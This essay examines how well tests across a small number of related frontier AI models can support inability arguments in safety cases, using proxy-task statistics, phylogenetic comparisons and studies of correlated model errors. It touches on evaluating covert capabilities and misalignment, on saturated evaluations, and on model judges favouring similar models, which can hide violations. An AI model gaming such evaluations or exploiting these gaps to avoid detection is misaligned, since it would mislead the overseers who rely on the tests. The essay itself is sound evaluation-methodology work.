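# Small numbers and shared origins of frontier models in tests of which tasks are harder

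## What it means to test a difficulty ordering across models

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, such as an attack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon. Developers use such arguments when they decide whether to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Testing the model directly on the threat task, the dangerous task that the argument has to rule out, could itself be dangerous. Evaluators therefore give the model a safer or cheaper proxy task. If the model fails the proxy task, they infer that it could not do the threat task either.

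Inferring that a model will fail the threat task because it fails the proxy requires a link between the two tasks, usually that the proxy is easier or is a step on the way to the threat task. A natural way to check the link is to test existing models on both tasks and look for any that fail the proxy but pass the threat task. However, there are few frontier models, they have much in common, and evaluators test some much more thoroughly than others. How much this weakens the check depends on what it is supposed to establish.

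### From a failed test to a claim of safety

Inability arguments usually form part of a safety case, a type of document long used in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer has to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and argue otherwise. In the paper's sketch of a case for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million. The inability argument for meeting this objective is that the model does not cross any of a list of capability "red lines".

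*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the steps for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. For this case the paper uses two proxies, one suite of exercises in discovering vulnerabilities and one in exploiting them. The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string from a target system, so a computer can grade them. Evaluators set a pass mark for each suite by measuring how people at different skill levels perform. If the model cannot help the non-expert reach the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" on these exercises, the developer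 concludes that it cannot do so against real infrastructure.

In their template, Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability, but they set a much stricter standard for an adequate proxy: failure on either suite must imply that the risk model is of no concern. A strong correlation can still have exceptions, and those exceptions are the main concern in a safety case. To support adequacy, they suggest experiments with human participants, expert judgement, and tests of how well people can forecast a model's results under new conditions. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that a model happens to be bad at. Failures on those tasks would be little evidence about the threat task.

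Goemans and colleagues make a similar assumption earlier in the template, where they advise developers to examine the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if a model cannot enable these, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is a claim about the order in which models acquire abilities, and it can be tested in the same way.

### Inability arguments by late 2026

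In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely, whether they said so or not, on the argument that their models were unable to cause harm. Two years later, that argument no longer holds for some harms and is harder to make for others. According to the system card discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, OpenAI has determined that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's safety case for cyberattacks therefore has to rest on safeguards. The inability argument is still available in narrower cases, such as AI self-improvement for Sol, which doesn't meet the "High" threshold that Astra does.

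Elsewhere, much still depends on it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, has examined Anthropic's assessments several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, but the sample was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key domains.

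The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers more capable models. Its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, opens with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skill to do harm without anyone noticing). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. Yet they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it implies that the conclusion depends mainly on the limits of the models'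 capabilities, and so on how well anyone can establish those limits.

Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Sudden changes could also undermine any check across existing models, since the model a developer wants to clear is often more capable than every model in the sample.

Proxies also become less useful as models improve. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for automated research. It was less confident than before because its best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to separate them. A model that passes a proxy may still be unable to do the threat task, but we can no longer infer this from failure on the proxy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated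 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Easier does not mean required

The link between a proxy task and a threat task can mean either of two claims. The difficulty ordering is the claim that more models pass the proxy task than pass the threat task. The prerequisite claim, which is stronger, is that any model able to do the threat task can also do the proxy task. A model that fails the proxy task but passes the threat task is a violation, and one genuine violation refutes the prerequisite claim. Ten invented models, A to J, are enough to show how the two claims differ.

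| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | 7 |
| Threat | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |

Seven models pass the proxy and four pass the threat task, so the difficulty ordering holds comfortably. If a developer clears any model that fails the proxy, it will clear G, H and I, the only three that fail, and all three can do the threat task. Of the seven models that pass the proxy, only J can. In this population, failing the proxy is a sign of danger, even though the proxy is the easier task by number of models that pass.

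Such a pattern can occur without contradiction. Suppose the proxy is a suite of exercises in exploiting software flaws and the threat task is gaining control of a company's network. Some models might be good at the exercises but poor at long operations, while others might gain control of the network through weak passwords, without exploiting a software flaw. The proxy would then measure only one route to the harm. Goemans and colleagues count a proxy as adequate if it resembles the *necessary* steps of an attack, and a step that attackers usually take is not necessary if the attack can succeed without it.

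The two claims also depend on different counts. Model J adds one pass to each task's total, so it does not affect the difficulty ordering, which depends on whether more models pass only the proxy than pass only the threat task. Here the counts are six and three. The prerequisite claim requires that no model pass only the threat task. If none does, the proxy must be at least as easy as the threat task, but the proxy can also be easier when some models pass only the threat task. Most of the evidence people offer for an ordering, such as average scores on two benchmarks, bears only on the totals.

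### Which models are informative

Only a model that passes the threat task can violate the prerequisite claim. If no model in the sample passes, the test cannot reveal that the claim is false. This is a problem for inability arguments, because developers most want to rely on them while no model can yet do the threat task. Once some models can, the claim can be tested, but the inability argument is then useful only for the other, mostly weaker, models. Cyberattacks may be reaching that stage now.

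A sample in which every model passes the proxy is no better, because it cannot show what failing the proxy would mean. Frontier models produce such samples on saturated evaluations, so an evaluator who wants failures has to test older or smaller models.

Including older and smaller models can make a proxy look more reliable than it is. Very weak models fail both tasks whether or not the prerequisite claim is true, so their failures are consistent with the claim but don't support it. Adding ninety such models to the ten in the table lowers the share of proxy-failing models that can do the threat task from three in three to three in 93, about 3 percent. It also raises the correlation between the two tasks from −0.80 to 0.14. The proxy now looks like a good safety test, even though G, H and I are as dangerous as before.

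Three of the four models that can do the threat task fail the proxy. Adding weak models to the sample does not change this fraction, so it is the better measure of whether the proxy is a prerequisite. If only four models in a table of a hundred pass the threat task, the table offers only four chances to observe a violation. The effective sample size is therefore the number of models that pass the threat task, plus any that fail the proxy but come close to passing the threat task.

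Researchers often cannot run the threat task itself because of safety or cost. They then have to substitute a harder but harmless task, and a result about that pair of tasks applies to the real threat only to the extent that the substitute resembles it.

### Ability, difficulty and chance

So far a model has simply been able or unable to do a task. Real results are noisier. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, and some apparent violations will be accidents. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gives a way to reason about this. It predicts each right or wrong answer from the test-taker's ability, written θ, and the question's difficulty, written *b*, on a common scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the formula is

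P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of passing is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches one as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. Suppose a model has ability 0, a proxy has difficulty −1 and a threat task has difficulty 1. The model passes the proxy with probability 0.73 and the threat task with probability 0.27. If its results on the two tasks are independent, it fails the proxy and passes the threat task about 7 percent of the time, violating the ordering even though the proxy is easier for every model.

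The frequency of violations depends on the gap between the two difficulties. Whatever the model's ability, the odds of a threat-only result against a proxy-only result are e^−(gap). For a gap of 2, that is roughly one violation for every seven models that pass only the proxy. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a second number, the discrimination, which measures how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a discrimination of 3 on both tasks and the same gap, the figure drops to about one in four hundred. The prerequisite claim is the limiting case as discrimination increases, where a model passes every task below its ability and fails every task above it, so violations vanish. At any finite discrimination the formula allows a few, so a researcher who finds one still has to determine whether the model lacks the proxy skill or failed by chance. Repeated attempts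 help to distinguish the two.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that a single ability drives both tasks, so a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. In the table, three of the ten models fail the proxy and four pass the threat task. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect 1.2 violations, and a shared ability should make that number even lower, but the table has three. In a large sample of independent models, an excess like that would be good evidence that the tasks draw on different skills, but with ten models it could be luck.

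### The models there are to test

Ten independent frontier models would be hard to find. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues described the developers as "a handful of private companies", and the number is still small. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment with four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* listed six new models from four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Google's Hydrogen and Neon, and Qwen4 Max from the Chinese company Alibaba.

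Each company also produces model versions quickly and does not release all of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports from a METR investigation that Anthropic had three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. Only researchers inside the company can include these models in a comparison, and the results will then have several rows that come from much the same people and methods.

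Models can be related in several ways. Nearly all of them learn from overlapping collections of web text, books and code. Some are different products that a developer tuned from the same base model, which is the result of the long first stage of training. A new version may inherit data, training methods or the base model itself from the previous one. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, can also make one company's model resemble a competitor's. Developers try to prevent this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company is "cracking down on distillation". A lineage is a group of models that share a base model, are successive versions, or were trained on one another's outputs.

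Suppose that G, H and I in the table belong to one lineage. Their three violations might then be a single quirk that one model acquired and the other two inherited. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent models that would carry as much information, would be well below ten. One genuine violation would still make the prerequisite claim false, but nobody could say how common such models are. Relatedness can also hide violations. If all the models that pass the threat task descend from one that happened to learn the proxy skill as well, the table will contain no violation, and a developer might mistake a trait inherited within one lineage for a general rule about how models acquire abilities.

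Unequal elicitation can also produce or conceal violations. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, attempts and fine-tuning that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. If evaluators test a model carelessly on the proxy and thoroughly on the threat task, it can appear to violate the ordering when it doesn't. Testing the proxy thoroughly and the threat task carelessly can hide a real violation.

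## How much a small set of related models can show

Suppose evaluators find ten models that can do the threat task, test each thoroughly on the proxy, and see all ten pass. The sample then contains no counterexample to the prerequisite claim. A developer would like to infer that the next model, if it fails the proxy, will be unable to do the threat task. Ten passes are weak support for that inference, and weaker still if the ten models are related.

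### Zero violations in independent models

Let π be the violation rate, meaning the share of models able to do the threat task that nevertheless fail the proxy. The prerequisite claim is that π is zero. Suppose evaluators test n informative models (those that can do the threat task), and suppose the models are independent, so that one model's result on the proxy makes no difference to the odds for another. Each passes the proxy with probability 1 − π, and all n pass with probability (1 − π)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of π at which such a clean result would still turn up 5 percent of the time:

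(1 − π)^n = 0.05, which gives π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten models that can do the threat task all pass the proxy, it is still quite possible that one in four such models would fail it. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent, because at any higher rate evaluators would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. With thirty models and no failures, the bound is 9.5 percent.

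Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same bound for early trials of new treatments. A few patients may have no side effects even when side effects are common, so the paper warns against inferring from such a result that the treatment is harmless. In its example, patients take a treatment alongside the cancer drug cisplatin, which can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take the combination and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the rate of hearing loss is below 31 percent. That is a reasonable standard when the next step is a larger trial, but a developer who relies on a proxy may be about to release the model and needs a much lower bound. Lowering the bound to under 5 percent would take 59 independent informative models.

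The bound applies to models that can do the threat task, but the developer has a model that failed the proxy and wants to know whether it can do the threat task. To work that out, the developer also has to estimate how likely the model was to be able to do the task before any testing, and how often a model that can't do it would fail the proxy. Suppose those estimates are 20 percent and 50 percent. If the violation rate is 26 percent, failing the proxy lowers the 20 percent only to about 11 percent. If the violation rate is 9.5 percent, it falls to about 4.5 percent. The true violation rate may be far lower, or zero, but the clean results cannot rule these values out. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case set a target of at most a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year, so a proxy tested on ten or thirty models could support only a small part of such a case.

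### Counting families

Medical and veterinary researchers have long worked with samples of relatives or neighbours. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that animals from the same farm tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of animals picked from the whole population. Researchers usually correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which the resemblance increases the variance of an average.

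To derive it, score each model 1 if it is a violation and 0 if it isn't, and let each score have variance σ². The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Now suppose the models come in families of size m. Any two members of a family have scores with correlation r, and the families are independent of one another. Each score adds its own variance σ² to the total, plus a covariance of rσ² with each of its m − 1 relatives, so the variance of the average becomes σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the sample size by it gives the number of independent models whose average would be equally precise:

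effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Thirty informative models in six families of five, with r = 0.8, have a design effect of 4.2 and an effective n of about 7. Using this effective n in the zero-violation formula raises the bound from 9.5 percent to about 34 percent. Other ways of dividing the same thirty models give very different results.

| Thirty informative models, no violations | r | Effective n | Upper bound on violation rate |
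|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Fifteen pairs | 0.8 | 16.7 | 16% |
| Six families of five | 0.8 | 7.1 | 34% |
| Three families of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 | 56% |
| One family of thirty | 0.8 | 1.2 | 91% |
| One family of thirty | 0.2 | 4.4 | 49% |

Testing more models from the same families barely helps. If each of the six families had a hundred members, the effective n would rise only from 7.1 to 7.5. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that when everyone in a cluster is identical, measuring more than one has no advantage.

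Small correlations within a family also matter more when the family is large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the example of a correlation of only 0.01 within clusters. This barely changes the variance when each cluster has ten people, but doubles it with a hundred and multiplies it by eleven with a thousand.

The same arithmetic puts a ceiling on what any number of models can show. Suppose every pair of models in the sample has correlation r, whatever lineage they belong to. The sample is then one big family, with m = n, and

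effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero and the effective n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. If r is 0.2, 300 models count as 4.9 independent models, and no sample can count as more than five. The bound therefore never drops below 45 percent.

The r in these formulas is the correlation between violations. Two models may have nearly the same average benchmark score and still differ in whether they fail the proxy, or they may share an unusual gap in their skills despite very different overall scores. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, which is closer to r than a comparison of average scores but still not the same quantity.

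### Why the correction is rough for rare events

The design effect describes how much an average varies, but it isn't enough to determine the chance of seeing no violations. That chance also depends on how the models resemble one another, and different patterns of resemblance can produce the same correlation between pairs.

Suppose that in each of the six families there is an 80 percent chance that all five members share a single result, and that otherwise their results are independent. Any two members then have a correlation of 0.8, as before. Calculating the exact probability of a clean sample gives an upper bound of 29 percent, so the 34 percent from the design effect was slightly too high. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that all thirty models share a single result, perhaps because they all learned from the same data, and that otherwise their results are independent.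 Every pair then has a correlation of 0.2, for which the design effect gives a bound of 49 percent. But the probability of a clean sample is at least 0.2 × (1 − π), which stays above 5 percent until π reaches 75 percent. The correct bound is therefore 75 percent, and it would be the same for three thousand models.

Statisticians also usually estimate r from the sample, but a sample without violations has no variation to estimate it from. *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*, by Ashley, Lee and Barden, describes how this distorts the results of a standard method that auditors use. The method, from Korn and Graubard's *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998), puts an effective sample size into the ordinary binomial bound. When auditors find no errors, the estimated variance is zero, the effective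 sample size is undefined, and the method uses the actual sample size instead. In an example from Korn and Graubard, a population is divided into clusters of 100 units, and every unit is positive in a tenth of the clusters. Someone who examines ten whole clusters will find no positives 35 percent of the time. The method then treats the sample as a thousand independent units and puts the upper limit at 0.3 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

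Counting the ten clusters instead of the thousand units gives 26 percent, which is safely above the true value. Evaluators without a good estimate of r could likewise count each family once, which amounts to setting r to 1. For the six families, this raises the bound only from 34 to 39 percent and avoids having to guess r. The bound can still be too low if the families themselves are related.

### Species that share ancestors

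Biologists met the same problem when they compared species. To find out whether two traits, such as brain size and body size, were correlated, they would plot one point per species and fit a line, as if each species had evolved separately. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, objected that species inherit much of what they have in common from shared ancestors. According to Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), the article revolutionised the field by forcing biologists to account for ancestry in their statistics.

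Felsenstein's worst case has forty species that descend from two ancestors, twenty from each. Brain size and body size drift randomly and independently of each other. The two ancestors still drift apart in both traits, so their descendants form two clusters, and a line fitted to all forty points runs from one cluster to the other. In his simulated data, an ordinary regression found a significant slope across all the species, although neither cluster had one on its own. He put the number of independent points closer to 3 than to 40.

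Random sampling does not solve the problem of shared origins. If two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical descendant species, a biologist who picks 50 of the 200 at random is still, in effect, studying two species. An evaluator who picks models at random from a public repository has the same problem if most of the models there are tuned versions of a few base models.

Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) applies Felsenstein's argument to the training data of AI models for biology. These data contain many near copies of the same protein or gene. The paper estimates that, across a large set of protein families, the effective number of sequences in a family is on average 41% of the actual number.

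Felsenstein's solution, independent contrasts, replaces the species with differences between relatives. He assumed that traits drift randomly, with a variance proportional to the length of the branch, and then worked down the tree:

1. Take two neighbouring species and subtract one trait value from the other. The difference depends only on what happened after they split.
2. Divide it by the square root of the two branch lengths added together, which puts all differences on the same scale.
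3. Replace the pair with their common ancestor, whose estimated value is the average of the two, with more weight on the species with the shorter branch.
4. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch, because its value is only an estimate, and repeat until one species is left.

For example, let the two species have trait values of 10 and 14 and branch lengths of 1 and 3. The difference is −4, and dividing it by the square root of the summed branch lengths, which is 2, gives a contrast of −2. The ancestor gets a value of 11 and an extra branch length of 0.75. Eight species produce seven contrasts, and the biologist then checks whether the contrasts in one trait correlate with those in the other.

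For AI models, the simplest comparison is between two versions tuned from the same base. Any quirk they both inherited cancels out, leaving only the changes in their skills since then. If the version that improved at the threat task usually improved at the proxy too, the two skills probably depend on each other in some way. This pattern doesn't establish the prerequisite claim, which allows no exceptions.

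Felsenstein admitted that biologists would hardly ever know the evolutionary tree in enough detail. For those cases he suggested using only pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, an idea he credited to a student he could not identify. This discards at least half the data, but it doesn't require biologists to know how the pairs are related to each other.

Later biologists asked how many independent species would give as much information as the related species on a tree. In *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, Bartoszek (2015) discusses a formula by Ané that inverts the matrix of correlations between all the species and adds up the entries of the result. For a tree of 49 mammals, the answer was about 6. If all correlations are equal, Ané's formula reduces to the one with the 1/r ceiling, but it also works for uneven families and for families that resemble each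 other. In the earlier example of six families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within families, adding a correlation of 0.2 between families lowers the effective n from 7.1 to 3.3 and raises the approximate bound to 60 percent.

Bartoszek considers Ané's measure too narrow because it reflects only how much can be learned about an average from the species. His alternative adds up the part of each species' variation that can't be predicted from the others. Thirty models with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair would count as about 25 by his measure and 4.4 by Ané's. The violation rate is an average, so Ané's figure is the relevant one here, though someone who wanted to know how diverse the models are could reasonably prefer Bartoszek's.

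### One ancestral change, many confirmations

The problem is worse for yes/no traits, such as passing or failing a task. Bartoszek notes that the effective sample size for such a trait cannot exceed the number of times it changed independently, however many species biologists observe.

All mammals, and only mammals, produce milk and have middle ear bones. Thousands of species confirm the association, but each trait arose once, on the branch that leads to the mammals. In 2015 the biologists Maddison and FitzJohn showed that standard tests report a significant correlation in such cases, which they called Darwin's scenario. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, worked out why. Let t be the length of the branch on which both traits arose and T the total length of the tree. If the traits are unrelated, each has to arise on that branch by chance,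 which has a probability of (t/T)². If they always change together, only one event has to happen there, with a probability of t/T. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities:

D = 2 ln(T/t)

D grows with the length of the tree. If the branch makes up a fiftieth of that length, D is 7.8. Adding species until the tree is twice as long raises D to 9.2, even though neither trait has arisen a second time.

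Uyeda and colleagues see some merit in the test. Over a large tree, either trait could have appeared or disappeared many more times, and it is a real coincidence that neither did. But they are suspicious of how researchers choose traits. Biologists tend to study the features that define a group, so they already know those features occur together. Evaluators could easily do the same with proxies. If they choose a proxy because existing models that pass the threat task also pass it, those models cannot serve as an independent test of the choice.

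Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, reproduced the false correlations. They generated a hundred data sets for Darwin's scenario and a hundred for a variant in which one trait arises once and the other then changes rapidly within the group that has the first. The correlated model beat the independent model every time, receiving on average 92.5 percent of the statistical support in Darwin's scenario and 99.96 percent in the variant. They blame the narrow choice of models. When they added one in which the pace of change varies across the tree for reasons unrelated to either trait, support for a correlation dropped drastically. Adding this model helps against false positives, but showing a true correlation would still require repeated events.

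Contrasts can also produce false correlations. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two unrelated traits that both changed abruptly on a single branch. The one extreme contrast from that branch often made the correlation between the traits significant.

For a prerequisite claim, n is the number of separate times training produced the ability to do the threat task. Suppose ten models can do the threat task and all ten pass the proxy, but all descend from a base model that acquired both skills in the same training run. Then n is 1 and the bound is 95 percent. If three base models had acquired the ability separately, the bound would be 63 percent. A single lineage can also count more than once. If two teams start from the same base model, which can't do the threat task, and train it to do so in different ways, each effort is a separate chance for a violation to appear.

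### Models also copy from other lineages

Felsenstein's method requires a tree of descent, and frontier models do not form one. A species gets nearly all its traits from its own ancestors, but a model can also acquire skills from a competitor's model through distillation. The difference between two sibling models may therefore include changes that began outside their branch. For example, one sibling may have acquired both the proxy skill and the threat skill from a third company's model, and the contrast would count that company's work as a new event.

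Separate lineages can also change in the same direction without copying. Felsenstein mentioned that weather and predators may act on several species at once. Similarly, AI developers compete for many of the same customers and try to do well on the same benchmarks. If they all train heavily on programming, their models may acquire two cyber skills together even though neither requires the other.

Both effects create correlations between families, so the 1/r ceiling applies. Ané's formula can account for these correlations without a tree, but evaluators must first obtain them. Evaluators have an advantage in one respect, because biologists must reconstruct ancestry from genes or anatomy, while a developer has records of how it made its own models, though not of how its competitors made theirs.

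### If the frontier models are the whole population

One might object that sampling is irrelevant here because there are at most a few dozen frontier models, and evaluators could test them all. If none is a violation, the violation rate is zero and doesn't need a bound.

For claims about existing models, this is right. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point with reports of burglary. If 99 percent of a city's residents report no burglaries, we can be more confident that there were none than if only 10 percent had reported. A regulator could test every model now on the market and learn whether any fails the proxy but passes the threat task, provided the tests brought out what the models can do. How the models are related would not affect the answer. To cover all existing models, the regulator would also have to test unreleased ones.

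A developer's safety claim, however, is about a model that was not in the census, usually the next one. The tested models are then evidence about what training tends to produce, so the number of independent cases matters again. Laplace's rule of succession gives rough odds. If all violation rates seem equally likely beforehand, then after n clean results the chance that the next informative model is a violation is 1/(n + 2). That is one in twelve for ten independent models, and about one in nine for the thirty related models that count as seven independent ones. Even these odds assume that the next model resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble each other, which is probably too generous because frontier models keep getting more capable.

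### When the next model comes from a tested lineage

A better objection is that, although the claim is about the next model, that model is usually related to ones evaluators have already tested. It may share a base model with several of them. The correlation between related models makes them less informative about models in general but more informative about each other.

If one member of a family can do the threat task and passes the proxy, the chance that another capable member fails the proxy is π(1 − r). With a violation rate π of 34 percent, a correlation r of 0.8 reduces this chance from 34 percent to about 7 percent. Evaluators who only want to clear one more member of a family should therefore prefer close relatives to a varied sample. This seems reasonable for a model that differs from a tested one only in tone or in its use of a particular file format.

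But this works only if the tested relative can do the threat task. If an earlier version could, its successor probably can too, and the developer will seldom want to argue that it can't. The objection is therefore most useful for smaller or cheaper siblings of a capable model. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable at AI self-improvement than GPT-6.2 Sol. If the two share a base model, Astra could help show what it means when Sol fails a proxy for that ability.

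The argument also depends on r staying high, and a new training method can lower it abruptly. For example, the models in a lineage might have learned to take over networks by first learning to exploit software flaws. The developer might then train the next version on long simulated operations in which stolen passwords work better than exploits, or remove exploit exercises from the training data as a precaution. Either change could produce a model that fails the exploit exercises but still takes over the network, even though every earlier model in the lineage that could take over the network could also pass the exercises. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the 7 percent in the earlier example becomes 27 percent.

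It is hard to predict how much a given change will matter. Adjusting a finished model's style is unlikely to separate two skills that developed together, but a new kind of reinforcement learning, a different mix of data or distillation from another lineage might. The developer could check by testing models from before and after the change on both tasks. However, the models from after the change will not be informative until one of them can do the threat task.

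## Shared mistakes among models, and what explains them

The bounds in the last section depend on r, the correlation between violations, but the values of r used there were only examples. The nearest measurements come from research on how often different models give the same wrong answers to exam questions. Most of these studies find far more agreement than chance would produce.

Models can fail the same question because they share an origin, or because the question is hard. If ten models fail a task because it is hard, an evaluator ranking tasks by difficulty can count each failure as separate evidence. But if they fail because they inherited the same gap from a common ancestor, the ten failures are only one piece of evidence, and counting them separately overstates how much evidence there is.

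### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed three sets of answers. The first came from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second came from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, for 1,800 ratings per model.

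Two good models agree on most exam questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They compared this count with a null model, an assumed pattern of answers for independent models, in which each model chooses at random among the wrong options. HELM's questions have three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine, and random choices would match 12.7 percent of the time overall.

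| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement from random choice | Pairs above random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 0.423 | 0.127 | 100% |
| HELM | 71 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 97.5% |

Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also handles images, chose the same wrong option 97 percent of the time, which is unsurprising if Meta built one on a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87 percent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An evaluator who assumed that models from different companies are independent would have counted these as two independent models.

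### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues ran a regression on pairs of models to find out which pairs agree most. They measured accuracy in standard deviations. For the résumés, accuracy is how closely a model's ratings followed human ratings, and the outcome is the correlation between two models' deviations from the human ratings.

| Effect on a pair's agreement | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
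|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (average accuracy, different companies) | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| First model's accuracy | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Second model's accuracy | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Share of variation explained | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

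On HELM, accuracy matters much more than whether two models come from the same company. For models from different companies, the regression predicts agreement of 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy and 0.52 if both are one standard deviation below. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02. On Hugging Face, the corresponding predictions are 0.45 and 0.39, and a shared architecture makes a bigger difference than the gap between them. Accuracy has a smaller effect there, possibly because Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on that leaderboard, which leaves less variation in accuracy.

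The standard errors are too small because this regression treats pairs of models as independent observations. The Hugging Face data contain 60,726 pairs but only 349 models, and each model appears in 348 pairs. The estimates themselves may still be about right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They start from the agreement that two models would show by chance, given their accuracies. If the models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and each question has K options, this is

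expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1)

The first term covers questions both get right. The second covers questions on which both are wrong and happen to pick the same option. They then compute the excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, independent models score 0 and identical models score 1. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options, not just its top choice, so two models almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose differently. Across more than 100 open-weight models, the researchers found that a model's average similarity to other developers' models of the same capability class rises with capability.

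This trend is a problem for anyone who tests orderings on frontier models, since the models that can do the threat task are usually among the most capable. But the trend could come partly from the questions. Suppose 3 percent of the questions on a four-option test have the wrong answer in the key, and the models are otherwise independent. Two models that can answer 60 percent of the questions will then pick the same option on 36 percent of the questions both are marked wrong on. For two models that can answer 93 percent, the figure is 83 percent. Good models make few real mistakes, so most of the shared answers marked wrong are actually correct. A trick question with one tempting option has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, like that of Goel and colleagues, treats all questions and all wrong answers alike, although some questions are harder than others and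 some wrong answers are closer to the truth.

Shared mistakes can also affect grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. If evaluators let a model grade the proxy task, it may therefore mark a related model's wrong answer as correct, and the results would miss a real violation.

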